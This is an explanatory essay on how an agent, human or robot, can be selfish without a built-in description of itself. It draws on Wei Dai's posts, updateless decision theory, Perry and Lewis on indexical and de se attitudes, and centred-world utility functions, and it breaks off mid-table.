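# How an agent can be selfish without a description of itself

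## What is puzzling about a selfish agent?

Selfishness, in the everyday sense, is the habit of giving one's own welfare more weight than other people's. Ethicists ask whether it is justified, and evolutionary biologists ask how it arose. A smaller literature, in decision theory and in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs, goals and choices), is about what has to be inside an agent for it to be selfish at all. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on goals, whether a person, an animal or a program.

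As far as anyone can tell, each human cares about himself more than about others. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2011) thought this needed an explanation, because no description of the person can have been in his brain at birth. A newborn has never seen his own face, knows no name for himself and has almost no history. Yet he grows up to favour one person out of several billion. His brain must hold that preference in some form, but it is not obvious which.

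One commenter under the post thought evolution had already answered this. In the commenter's thought experiment, agents either die or leave a single descendant and then die, so kinship plays no part. They start with many different decision rules, and each can spend effort on raising or lowering any agent's chances. After a few generations, the survivors are mostly agents that spend everything on themselves, along with a few small groups whose members help one another. Those groups tend to fall apart as members die or help the wrong agent. Dai did not dispute that evolution made people selfish. But natural selection explains only why a selfish rule spreads, and he was asking what rule someone would write to program selfishness into a machine.

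### Two meanings of "selfish"

Some of the disagreement under the post was about what "selfish" means. A reader suggested that it ordinarily means caring about the welfare of a particular individual, and thought such an agent would not be very hard to build. Dai replied that he meant something else. When pressed, he accepted "caring about the welfare of a particular individual (that happens to be myself)", but only with the parenthesis. One reply concluded that he had formally defined "selfish" to mean selfish.

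A bodyguard might put his client's survival above everything, including his own life. The client, if he is selfish enough, ranks the outcomes in the same order. The bodyguard's preference is easy to explain because he has met the client, knows his name and face, and could write down whom he is protecting. Another person given the bodyguard's preference would still care about the client, whereas another person given the client's selfishness would care about himself. Commenters on Dai's post raised similar cases, such as an agent that rides in the backpack of the person it cares about, or an AI that a selfish agent writes to look after its author. Each of these agents serves a single individual, but none is selfish in Dai's sense.

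So to care about a particular individual, an agent needs only a way to identify that individual, which it can learn from acquaintance or its builder can write in. Caring about an individual because it is oneself is odder, because two people can be selfish in exactly the same way and want opposite things. Ann and Ben are both starving, and there is one loaf. Ann wants Ann to eat, and Ben wants Ben to eat, though neither has a value that the other lacks. If a plain ranking of outcomes were copied from Ann to Ben, Ben would want Ann to eat.

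### Utility, models and the place of the agent

Decision theory describes what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A dry walk might get 10 and a wet one −2. Since agents rarely know which outcome they will get, they compare plans by expected utility. As Peter de Blanc (2009) describes in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, the agent works out the futures that could follow from a plan, scores each one, and averages the scores, weighted by probability. If the chance of rain is one in four, the walk has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7.

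To work out possible futures, an agent needs a world model, which is its internal representation of what exists and how it changes. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes a household robot built to collect spare change, whose model contains everyday objects, people and pets, with rough rules for how they behave. The robot's utility function takes the contents of that model as its input. An agent also revises its model as it learns. In the standard Bayesian picture, it does this by updating, which means dropping the possibilities that an observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. For example, heads and tails each have probability one half before a fair coin lands, and tails has probability one after the agent sees tails.

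This leaves open where the agent itself belongs in the picture. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) approaches the question through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

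Emmy, like every human being, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world that she reasons about and acts on. The environment she wants to improve contains her, and her decisions are facts about it. She is smaller than her environment and cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can change herself, and she can also break. There may be other copies of her.

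Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter. At step *k* it chooses its action *a* by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that could be the environment. When run on a universal computer *U* and fed the agent's actions, it prints a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so if a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program fit the past equally well, the shorter one counts four times as much. The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards from now until the last step *m*. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. Each maximum picks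 the agent's best available action, and each sum averages over what the environment might send back.

No term in the rule describes AIXI. The rewards arrive down a channel, and AIXI never has to work out whose they are. This is convenient, but it also makes AIXI a poor model of Emmy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that it acts on the environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment could overwrite. There is also a technical obstacle, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could in a certain sense simulate, and AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from the hypotheses, so any guarantee that relied on its being among them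 no longer applies.

Emmy does not have this advantage. A good model of her world includes her as one object among many, and possibly as several objects. For her to be selfish, something has to determine which object her self-concern is about.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai's answer to his own question also draws on updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had proposed two years earlier. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm, *S*, as one of its parts. The agent has preferences about how such world-programs run. When it receives an input, it considers how each possible output would affect the runs of every program it cares about, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. Its observations never lead it to set the probability of a world to zero. *Embedded Agency* describes this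 more loosely as the agent doing whatever its earlier self would have committed to do.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices very well, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100, the prediction is perfect and utility is money. An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends with $100 either way. An agent using UDT therefore pays, even after the coin has come up heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails world probability zero and keeps its money.

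The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse Omega when asked, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. This gives an updating agent a motive to rewrite itself before the toss. An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own values and decision theory, it would not choose to change them. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives a simple example of values that meet this condition. An agent that cares only about paperclips, given the chance to build a successor, builds another agent that cares only about paperclips.

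### Dai's three designs

Dai used these pieces to list the ways someone could build a selfish agent under current theory. He found three and had a complaint about each.

One way to make an agent selfish is to compute its utility from its own inputs, as AIXI does. De Blanc calls this a perception-determined utility function, and counts pleasure minus pain as one but not the number of living humans. An agent with this design is selfish without a description of anybody. As one of Dai's commenters noted, a person is connected only to his own nervous system, so he feels only his own pleasures and pains, and what would need explaining is concern for pains he cannot feel.

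The idea that people care only about their own perceptions looks wrong as a complete account of them, even if it describes part of them. A commenter on de Blanc's post imagined a dying friend and two pills. One cures the friend but leaves you convinced for life that he is dead. The other lets him die but leaves you convinced that he is well, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. A person who cared only about his own perceptions would take the second pill, and the commenter presumed that you would not. Someone also argued that every utility function must be about one's own experience, because a person has only the state of his own mind to decide with. De Blanc replies that the calculation takes place inside the agent's mind, but the futures it scores can contain other people, and the score can depend on them.

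Dai objects that the perception design is not reflectively consistent, because such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Some readers doubted that this follows for AIXI, which deals in programs and sequences of observations and has no obvious way to learn Omega's terms. Dai answered with a cut-down AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin, each with probability one half. When this agent is told that the coin fell on the losing side, it gives that environment probability one and refuses to pay. The example shows how the refusal comes about, but it assumes that the terms are already built into the two environments, and the doubters had asked how they got there. Another reader wondered whether counterfactual mugging has a right answer at all, and Dai gave him the plainer case of an egoist who is about to be copied and foresees that his copies will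 not treat each other as he would now like.

Another design has a world-determined utility function, one computed from the state or history of the world with no individual marked out in it, and writes a sufficiently detailed description of the agent into that function when the agent is created. A robot might leave the factory with a full specification of its own body and program, and an instruction to promote the welfare of whatever fits. UDT can use a function of this sort, and since the function never changes, Dai had no complaint about its reflective consistency. His complaint was that it cannot be how humans work, since they are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. (Whether a description would give the robot selfishness in Dai's sense, or only devotion to an individual who happens to be the robot, is a further question.)

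The remaining design also has a world-determined utility function, but lets it change with experience. Dai describes a variant of UDT that starts out caring about everyone. Each time the agent observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. A newborn of this kind might see a particular crack in the ceiling and stop caring about everyone who has not seen it. After a few thousand observations, he would care only about himself. The design is ingenious because experience makes the agent selfish without giving it a description of itself. But Dai objects that this agent, like the one that runs on perceptions, is not reflectively consistent. Once it has seen heads, it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen tails, so it gives no weight to that version's $10,000 and does not pay Omega.

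One commenter tried to repair the changing design by keeping the goal fixed and making the agent uncertain about it. From the start, the agent would want whatever is good for the individual it turns out to be, and observations would only tell it which individual that is. The commenter added that this seems to lead back to the design with a fixed description.

Dai did not think his complaints showed that people are unselfish. He found it plausible that humans are guided by perceptions or by changing values, or that they once were and have since turned themselves into agents with a fixed description. He concluded only that selfishness may pose as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

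A reader found a gap in his list, however, and described it in the comments. The three designs specify the favoured individual through the agent's perceptions, through a written description, or by eliminating everyone else. The reader suggested using a pointer instead. The brain would store no facts about the person it favours, only an instruction that picks out whoever the brain belongs to. Someone else objected that people surely do know themselves from others at a low, instinctive level. The reply was that such knowledge falls well short of a detailed description but is enough to point to one.

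## Why is a description of oneself not enough?

An agent can have a true and detailed description of itself without realising that it is the one described. This is a difficulty for any attempt to make an agent selfish by writing a description into it, and it would remain even if newborns were born with such a description. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979).

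### The shopper with the torn bag

Perry once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. He pushed his cart down one side of a tall counter and back along the other. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never seemed to catch up. Eventually he realised that the torn bag was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

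While he searched the store, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. This was true, and Perry was that shopper. But for someone who wants to help, that belief is a reason to look for the shopper, which Perry was already doing. He had no reason to look in his own cart until he thought "I am making a mess."

Learning another fact about the shopper would not by itself make Perry stop. Suppose a loudspeaker announces that John Perry is making a mess. Perry will stop if he also believes "I am John Perry", but otherwise he will keep looking, now for a man of that name. On its own, the announcement explains his stopping no better than "de Gaulle is making a mess" would, since that would stop anyone who believed he was de Gaulle.

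A fuller description has the same problem. If Perry hears that the culprit is the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he will look for someone with a beard, unless he believes "I am the only bearded philosopher here". Anderson and Perlis generalize this point in *The roots of self-awareness*. For any description F, a thinker can get from "the one making the mess is F" to "I am the one making the mess" only by believing "I am F". Replacing "I" with a description therefore always requires another belief that contains "I".

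Seeing the culprit does not help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself and takes it for a shopper in the next aisle. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess," and then speeds up to catch him.

"I" is an indexical, an expression whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Similar cases arise with "now" and "here", which are also indexicals. A professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up from his desk only when he thinks "it starts now". Two lost campers can agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

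Perry's solution was to separate what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which will lead each of them to look in his own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. An onlooker who sees the sugar falling from Perry's cart has the same belief about Perry that Perry ends up with, but he is in a different state and doesn't look in his own cart. The state therefore matters more than the belief in explaining behaviour.

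### Two gods who know everything else

Perry could at least have looked in his cart. One might think that a person who knew all the facts would never be in his position. David Lewis argued otherwise in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). (The Latin distinguishes attitudes towards what a sentence expresses from attitudes about oneself.)

Lewis describes two gods who know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis thinks this is surely possible, and suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell where he is looking from. If one of them found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before, but he would not have learnt a new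 fact about what the world is like, because he already knew all of those facts.

Some philosophers would say that the gods do lack a fact. They believe in a second world that is just like the first in every quality, except that the two gods have swapped places. On this view, a god who does not know which mountain he is on does not know which of the two worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if the god on the tallest mountain were told that his world is the first one, he would still not know which of its two mountains is his.

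The same is true of what the gods want. Suppose they both want to live in exactly the world they are in and no other. Their preference about worlds is as specific as it can be, yet neither has to care which god he is. If one of them then came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more, but he would not want the world to be any different. Selfish preferences are of this kind.

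### Centred worlds

Lewis describes such wants by adapting an idea that W. V. Quine tried and then dropped. A cat is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Picking out possible worlds is not enough to describe this want, because a world may contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, and it is unclear whether the cat wants or fears that world. Quine's idea was to mark a point inside one of the cats, and Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and, where it matters, a marked time in that individual's life. The cat wants the centred worlds whose marked cat is on a roof.

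An ordinary utility function, U(*w*), depends only on the world *w*, while a utility function over centred worlds, U(*w*, *i*), also depends on the marked individual *i*. In the example of Ann, Ben and their single loaf, let U(*w*, *i*) be 1 if *i* eats in *w*, and 0 otherwise.

| | Ann eats | Ben eats |
|---|---|---|
| U(*w*, Ann) | 1 | 0 |
| U(*w*, Ben) | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Ben have the same function. They disagree about the loaf because each uses a different individual as its second argument, *i*. If its value never depended on *i*, the function would be an ordinary U(*w*), such as one that counts the people who eat and assigns 1 to both worlds.

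We can replace *i* with a name. "1 if Ann eats, 0 otherwise" is an ordinary function of the world, and it ranks the two outcomes as Ann does. But it no longer shows what Ann's selfishness has in common with Ben's, and Ann can't use it if she doesn't know that she is Ann.

Lewis's example of someone in that position is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac he borrows from Perry, who is lost in a library. From the books around him, Lingens learns that two amnesiacs are lost in libraries, and he works out that he is one of them. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and will get out by going down, while the other is low in the stacks of the Widener library and will get out by going up.

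Suppose both men go down. One gets out and the other does not, and whether Lingens is pleased depends on which of them he is. U(*w*) can give this world only one number. U(*w*, *i*) gives it 1 with the Stanford man marked and 0 with the Widener man marked. According to Lewis, decision theory needs very little alteration to allow for this. Lingens spreads his probabilities over centred worlds and averages as before:

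$$EU = \sum_{(w,\,i)} P(w,i)\;U(w,i)$$

If he thinks it 70 per cent likely that he is the man at Stanford, going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has an expected utility of 0.3. Learning more about who is lost where would not change these figures unless he also learned something about where he himself was.

### How a self-description fails

A designer who can use only U(*w*) must pick out the favoured individual by some description D, so that the utility is 1 if whoever fits D eats. Dai's design with a built-in description uses this sort of function, and whether the function works depends on what D contains.

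Suppose a philosopher favours whoever fits the description "the bearded philosopher in the Safeway", and one loaf is left on the shelf. If a second bearded philosopher is in the shop, the description fits them both. The first then has no reason to reach for the loaf himself, since his preference doesn't distinguish between the two men.

The next morning he shaves, so the description now fits only the other man, and he gives that man the loaf. But shaving doesn't usually make a selfish man generous. Perry used a similar case about belief. A shopper who thinks of himself as the bearded philosopher in the Safeway may have forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P instead. His belief that the bearded philosopher is making a mess is then false, but he is still right that he himself is making one.

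A longer description would be less likely to fit someone else. In principle, 33 well-chosen yes-or-no facts can single out one person among eight billion, because 2 to the power 33 is about 8.6 billion. But a newborn has had no chance to learn those 33 facts about herself. Her genes could supply some of them, but an identical twin would inherit the same ones.

Even 33 correct answers would single her out only among people who actually exist, but a utility function also has to score worlds that might have existed. A description that worked in all of them would have to be far richer. Lewis argues that a description of the philosopher David Hume would have to fit nobody else in this world and, in other possible worlds, separate those who count as Hume from those who only come close. He does not know of such a description, and he doubts that Hume did.

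Hume could still think about himself, and so can small children. Ismael argues in *Me, again* that people can use "I" to refer to themselves without any idea that singles them out, and even without knowing what a self is. A child who says that she enjoyed the ice cream yesterday and wants more has not checked that the person who ate it fits a description. This is some evidence that human selfishness does not depend on a description either, though Ismael is writing about reference and not about what people want.

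Even a complete description of Ann can fail to pick her out. Suppose a machine copies her atom for atom while she sleeps and leaves the two Anns in identical rooms, one to the east and one to the west. Only the east room gets breakfast. If D lists everything about Ann's body and memories, it fits both Anns, so a function that rewards feeding whoever fits D cannot distinguish the one who eats from the one who goes hungry. The designer could add "in the east room" to D, but the western Ann has the same D in her head, so she would then want her double to have the breakfast, and neither Ann knows which room she is in. U(*w*, *i*) avoids this problem. It assigns the world 1 with the eastern Ann marked and 0 with the western Ann marked, so each Ann wants to be the one who eats.

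A description of oneself is not enough even if it fits nothing else. Real agents may seldom have perfect duplicates, and a robot's maker could give it a unique serial number, so that the robot would care about unit 4071. But unless something also led it to treat unit 4071 as itself, it would care about that unit as a bodyguard cares about his client.

Molyneux and Teller give a human example in *Modeling De Se Belief*. Perry works for a lottery, sending out the prizes. He learns that a Mr Perry has won and posts the money to the address on file, not realising that he is the winner. He has made himself rich while trying to make someone else rich. Molyneux and Teller treat acting to make oneself rich as a different kind of act from acting to make a certain man rich, when that man happens to be oneself. The first is on the face of it selfish and the second altruistic, even when the same person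 ends up with the money.

### Is there anything special about "I"?

Some philosophers think that Perry and Lewis concluded too much from their examples. Stokke separates two claims that people have drawn from the examples. Essentialism is the claim that an agent needs thoughts about itself as itself in order to act intentionally. Exceptionalism is the claim that such thoughts require a change in the usual theory of belief and desire.

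*The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017) describes Perry and Lewis as asking theorists to give up either the assumption that different people can believe the same thing or the assumption that what they believe is true or false absolutely. Lewis gave up the second. He discusses a madman named Heimson who believes that he is Hume. Hume believed that he was Hume too, and their heads may match in every respect that matters to the belief. On Lewis's account, both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume. Only Hume has it, so the same belief is true of him and false of Heimson.

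Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject both claims in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). Essentialism implies that an explanation of an action is "necessarily incomplete" if it mentions no indexical thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* puts it. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Cappelen and Dever say their strategy is to give examples of explanations that don't mention indexical thoughts. One successful example would be enough to refute essentialism. In the shopper's case, such an explanation might be that Perry wanted the floor to be clean, believed that Perry's bag was torn, and fixed Perry's bag.

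The obvious objection is that Perry could believe all this and not look in his own cart. The sceptics answer with cases like one about Superman in Metapsychology's review of *The Inessential Indexical*. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not know that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. If she is falling from a roof, "she believed that Superman could fly" explains why she shouts for him, and "she believed that Clark Kent could fly" does not. Explanations of actions in general do not always survive swapping two names for the same thing, which philosophers call Frege's puzzle. Morgan (2023) notes that both Cappelen and Dever and Ofra Magidor develop the suggestion that the famous cases show only this. On their view, "I" and "John Perry" differ in the same way as "Superman" and "Clark Kent".

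Magidor's "The Myth of the De Se" (2015) mainly criticises Lewis. Magidor describes the myth as the idea that attitudes about oneself pose a special challenge, and considers Lewis's argument for replacing worlds with centred worlds its most influential defence. Ruth Millikan made a different objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). To act on something, an agent has to take account of its relation to that thing, such as how far away a cup is. Millikan argued that these relations are not, in general, the relation between a speaker's "I" or "this" and what the word refers to.

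In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) complains that most of his critics have misread him. He meant that other people can learn something from a speaker's choice of indexical. If Jane tells her office-mate that a meeting starts at noon and then runs off, he does not know why, but he would if she had said that it starts now. Perry denies claiming that Jane needed an inner word for "now" to run. This concedes a good deal to the sceptics, at least about essentialism.

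Torre and Weber give the best reply on Lewis's behalf in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*. Objective information can end Lois's ignorance. Once someone tells her that Clark Kent is Superman, she will shout for either. The gods already have all the objective information, but they still don't know which god they are, so their ignorance cannot be the same kind as hers. The two Anns are in much the same position but need no divine knowledge, so their example also works for a sceptic who denies that the gods are possible. Even with complete plans of the building and a film of the copying, each Ann would still have to find out which room she was in.

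The reply does not rescue essentialism, however, because the lottery clerk intentionally posts a prize to himself without thinking of himself as the winner. The reply also does not prove that Lewis's theory is the only workable one. Lewis presumed there were others, and thought Perry's account worked as well as his own but was more complicated.

### What a designer still has to supply

Molyneux and Teller find a gap in Lewis's account that matters more for building an agent. Lewis explains beliefs about oneself as properties that one ascribes to oneself, but he never explains what doing so involves. The notation U(*w*, *i*) has the same gap, because it has a place for the agent but doesn't determine how the agent comes to fill that place correctly.

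Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. It has a rule that anything leaking oil needs repair, and a repair procedure that tells it to find the thing, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. Suppose its beliefs include the sentence "I am leaking oil". The robot searches for something called "I" and most likely reports that it cannot find it. So having the word "I" in a belief is not enough to produce the right behaviour.

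A description of oneself is not necessary either. Anderson and Perlis add a line to the procedure so that the robot drives to the repair shop if the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4", and otherwise finds, grabs and tows the leaking robot. Now the robot goes for repair when it believes "JP-B4 is leaking oil", though none of its beliefs contain "I". The symbol "JP-B4" has this effect because the program connects it, and no other symbol, to the robot's own wheels.

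The sceptics can accept all of this. If they are right, a designer can use an ordinary name, without a special kind of belief or a special theory of what beliefs are about. But the designer still has to connect one symbol to the agent's own body, and adding descriptions to the symbol will not do that.

An ordinary name also causes a practical problem when someone copies the program unchanged into a second robot, KQ-C5. KQ-C5 then drives itself to the repair shop when JP-B4 leaks, and when KQ-C5 itself leaks, it goes looking for KQ-C5 to tow it. The manufacturer could edit the name in every robot it sells, or it could use the same symbol in all of them and connect it to each robot's own sensors and wheels. Perry thinks living things came to work the second way because one design could then serve millions of creatures that each had to act in a different place.

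## How can an agent be selfish without a description of itself?

A year after asking where selfish values come from, Dai briefly answered the question for humans in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. People's everyday models of the world contain themselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic objects. Dai writes that a human can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the others. For example, someone's pain appears in the model as something like a tag on the object for that person, and a selfish human gives more weight to the tags on "SELF" than to those on other objects.

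The distinguished object is the one entry in an agent's world model that the agent's perception and planning treat as the agent itself. Labeling an entry "I" matters only if other parts of the agent use that entry. Otherwise, a robot that believes "I am leaking oil" may still go looking for something called "I".

### How the entry works

Suppose a robot shares a room with another robot and two chargers. Its world model might be no more than a table.

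| Entry | Kind | Position | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | robot | by the door | 3 |
| B | robot | by the window | 7 |
| C | charger | north wall | – |
| D | charger | south wall | – |

The robot's memory also contains the line "self = A", which makes A the distinguished object.

When the robot's battery gauge reads 2, the program writes 2 in the charge column of whichever entry it is set to update, here A, without first checking that A is the robot with the gauge. When the camera shows a charger two metres ahead, the program works out the charger's position from A's. The program has no gauge reading for B, so it can only estimate B's charge, perhaps from how slowly B moves.

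The program uses the same line to plan. To predict the effect of sending "forward" to the motors, it copies the table and moves A forward in the copy. It moves B only as it predicts B would move regardless of the command. The utility function then reads A's charge in each predicted table, and the program sends the motors the commands that lead to the highest expected charge.

Nothing in this procedure describes the robot. The table may eventually contain A's colour, weight and serial number, but the program never uses them to pick which entry to update, move or score. If someone sprays the robot red while its camera is off, the table will go on listing A as blue, but the robot will still charge its own battery.

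People can be far more wrong about themselves than this. In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock imagine that Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, wakes up believing about himself everything that Elvis Presley believes about himself, much as Heimson believed that he was Hume. Lingens still refers to Lingens when he says "I", and if he is hungry and selfish, he will feed Lingens.

### What makes it an entry for this robot

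The line "self = A" could appear in any number of robots, so it cannot be what makes A stand for one particular robot. Vladimir Nesov, who suggested a pointer in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, thought that what a goal refers to can depend on where the goal is. A selfish goal favours the individual in the same place as the agent that has it.

Nesov compared this to a file offset, a number that gives the position of some data in a file. Suppose a computer stores the offset 200, and a phone number begins 200 characters into its file. If someone copies the offset to a computer with a different file, it will point to something else, perhaps the middle of a recipe. But if someone moves the whole computer to another room, the offset will still point to the phone number, even though it doesn't describe the phone number.

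The robot's memory card behaves in the same way. If an engineer moves the card to the other robot, entry A will at first still record the first robot's nearly flat battery and its position by the door. Then the second robot's gauge overwrites the charge, its camera corrects the position, and the program's commands move the second robot's wheels. The same line of text now makes the program keep the second robot's battery charged. If the engineer had instead carried the first robot into another building with the card still inside, the program would have continued to keep the first robot's battery charged.

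An agent's brain or electronics need not be in the same place as the body its goals concern. Ismael and Pollock describe an agent whose electronics hang from the ceiling and control robot hands that ride around the floor on electric carts. The agent's goals can concern those hands because signals run between them and the electronics. People's brains and bodies normally travel together, so for people Nesov's wording gives much the same result.

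Ismael had already used a similar idea to explain how people locate themselves. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) compares a mind that navigates with an internal model to a person using a map. The map shows the same streets to everyone, so the person also needs something like the red dot that marks where she is. Ismael and Pollock point out that the dot marks a physical place by being there. It also marks a point on the map, and so connects the map to the street. The moving pointer on a satellite navigation device does the same.

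The dot is useful because it is a fixed point, where a representation coincides with what it represents. Ismael's example is −40 degrees, which is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Someone who knows this, and knows that a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree, can convert any other temperature. Water boils 140 Celsius degrees above −40, which is 252 Fahrenheit degrees above it, so water boils at 212 °F. In the same way, someone who knows her own position on a map, the map's scale and which way the map faces can work out where everything else on it is. The robot does this each time it places a charger two metres ahead of A.

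In Ismael's account, a self-modelling mind separates the way the world is from its own situation, which it treats as a value to fill in. It decides, acts, perceives the result and updates its image of itself, which it then uses in its next decision. Its model represents its body as the piece of matter it controls most directly, and through which it affects everything else. Ismael adds that such a system can follow the rules for using a fixed point without representing those rules. Likewise, the robot has to predict and act as if A were the thing its motors move, but it doesn't need to believe this.

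Entry A is somewhat vague, since it could stand for the robot's battery, its processor or the whole machine. While these stay together, the robot will behave the same way whichever one it stands for. Ismael and Pollock make a similar point about the pointer on a navigation device, which could designate the pointer itself, the device or the device's location without making any difference to the user. They also argue for a much stranger view, which they call nolipsism, that there may be no selves at all. They think that "I" cannot designate the body, and that a robot with humanlike cognition would believe "I exist" and be wrong. But they also hold that reasoning with "I" works equally well whether or not "I" designates anything, so one can accept their account of what "I" does without accepting nolipsism.

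### Which instructions an agent obeys

Molyneux and Teller use the connection between thought and action to explain what makes a belief a belief about oneself. In their model, an agent keeps a file on each object it has come across, containing its beliefs about the object and objectives that concern it. When the agent decides that two files are about the same thing, it links them, and from then on whatever is in one counts as being in the other.

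One file has the heading "Designated Agent". Deliberation ends in a conclusion of the form "instruct this agent to do that". If that agent's file links to the Designated Agent file, the instruction goes down an internal channel and the agent obeys it. Otherwise, it goes out on a kind of public address system for someone else to follow.

Perry's shopper would start with a file on the messy shopper that contains the objective that this person patch the bag. When he sees a man in a loud shirt in a mirror, with sugar running out of the man's cart, he links his file on that man to the one on the messy shopper. At this point, he can only call out to the man. Then he realises that he is the man in the mirror, which in the model means linking the man's file to the Designated Agent file. This link changes both what he believes and what he is trying to do, because the objective now reaches the Designated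 Agent file. The instruction goes down the internal channel, and he bends down to patch the bag.

Molyneux and Teller think the shopper's belief is about himself, in the sense that matters, because it is on the file whose instructions he obeys. They reject the reverse explanation, that he acts because he has acquired a special sort of belief. So they avoid calling the file "Me", which might suggest that the agent must already understand what "me" means. Their model also accounts for the clerk who posts a lottery prize to himself without knowing it. His objective is on a file about a Mr Perry that has no link to the Designated Agent file.

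Molyneux and Teller consider the objection that treating beliefs about oneself as simply the ones that trigger action may be no more informative than Lewis's unexplained notion of ascribing a property to oneself. They answer that their model shows how the internal channel fits in with the rest of deliberation, and that one could connect perception to the same file. For instance, a camera might supply the sentence "there is a large round red object five feet away from ___", with the Designated Agent in the blank. This is a good answer for a designer, who could build the system from their account, but it is only a sketch of a psychological theory. The model handles only simple beliefs about particular things, and Molyneux and Teller don't claim that human brains work this way.

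### Two robots with one program

To see how the distinguished object affects an agent's preferences, suppose robot N is at the north charger and robot S is at the south charger. Both run the program "maximise the charge of the object marked as self". The available power allows three outcomes, (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), where the first number is N's charge and the second is S's.

| | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | (0, 10) |
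|---|---|---|---|
| U(*w*, N) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| U(*w*, S) | 0 | 6 | 10 |

N ranks the outcomes from left to right, and S ranks them from right to left. No function U(*w*) can produce both rankings, because it would have to give (10, 0) a higher number than (6, 6) to match N's ranking and a lower one to match S's. The single function U(*w*, *i*), which gives the charge of *i* in *w*, produces both.

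The robots still agree on some things. If the alternative to sharing is a fair coin toss for all the power, each robot expects a charge of 5 from the toss and is certain of 6 from sharing, so both prefer to share even though neither cares about the other.

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, describes two copies of an agent that has a goal such as "gain resources". The copies push their shared environment towards different states, so Skalse says they are optimising different utility functions. Robert Miles commented that source code containing "me" or "I" is not yet a utility function, because it gives no numbers to states of the world until someone specifies the agent. In the notation above, the code supplies U, and the robot that runs the code supplies *i*. Another commenter imagined two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. They fight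 over dollars because Bob's pointer leads to his own wallet, even though he is a clone of Alice.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a political example. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. If we replaced "my country" with the name of each country, their beliefs would no longer be the same. Similarly, copies of a selfish agent all share the goal "everything to me!", but each wants a different outcome. Copies of an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips all want the same outcome, whether or not their goal is stated with pronouns.

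An outside observer needs the same index to infer a physical system's preferences. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) proposes a way to assign utility functions to physical structures, using data that include when each structure exists. The paper notes that without this information, identical structures at different times would have identical utility functions. None of them could then have a preference about its own happiness without having the same preference about the happiness of all the others.

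Now N and S swap places, so that N is at the south charger and S is at the north. The table compares the selfish program with one that favours "the robot at the north charger" and one that favours "robot N". It shows the outcome each robot likes best when both run the same program.

| Program | Before the swap | After the swap |
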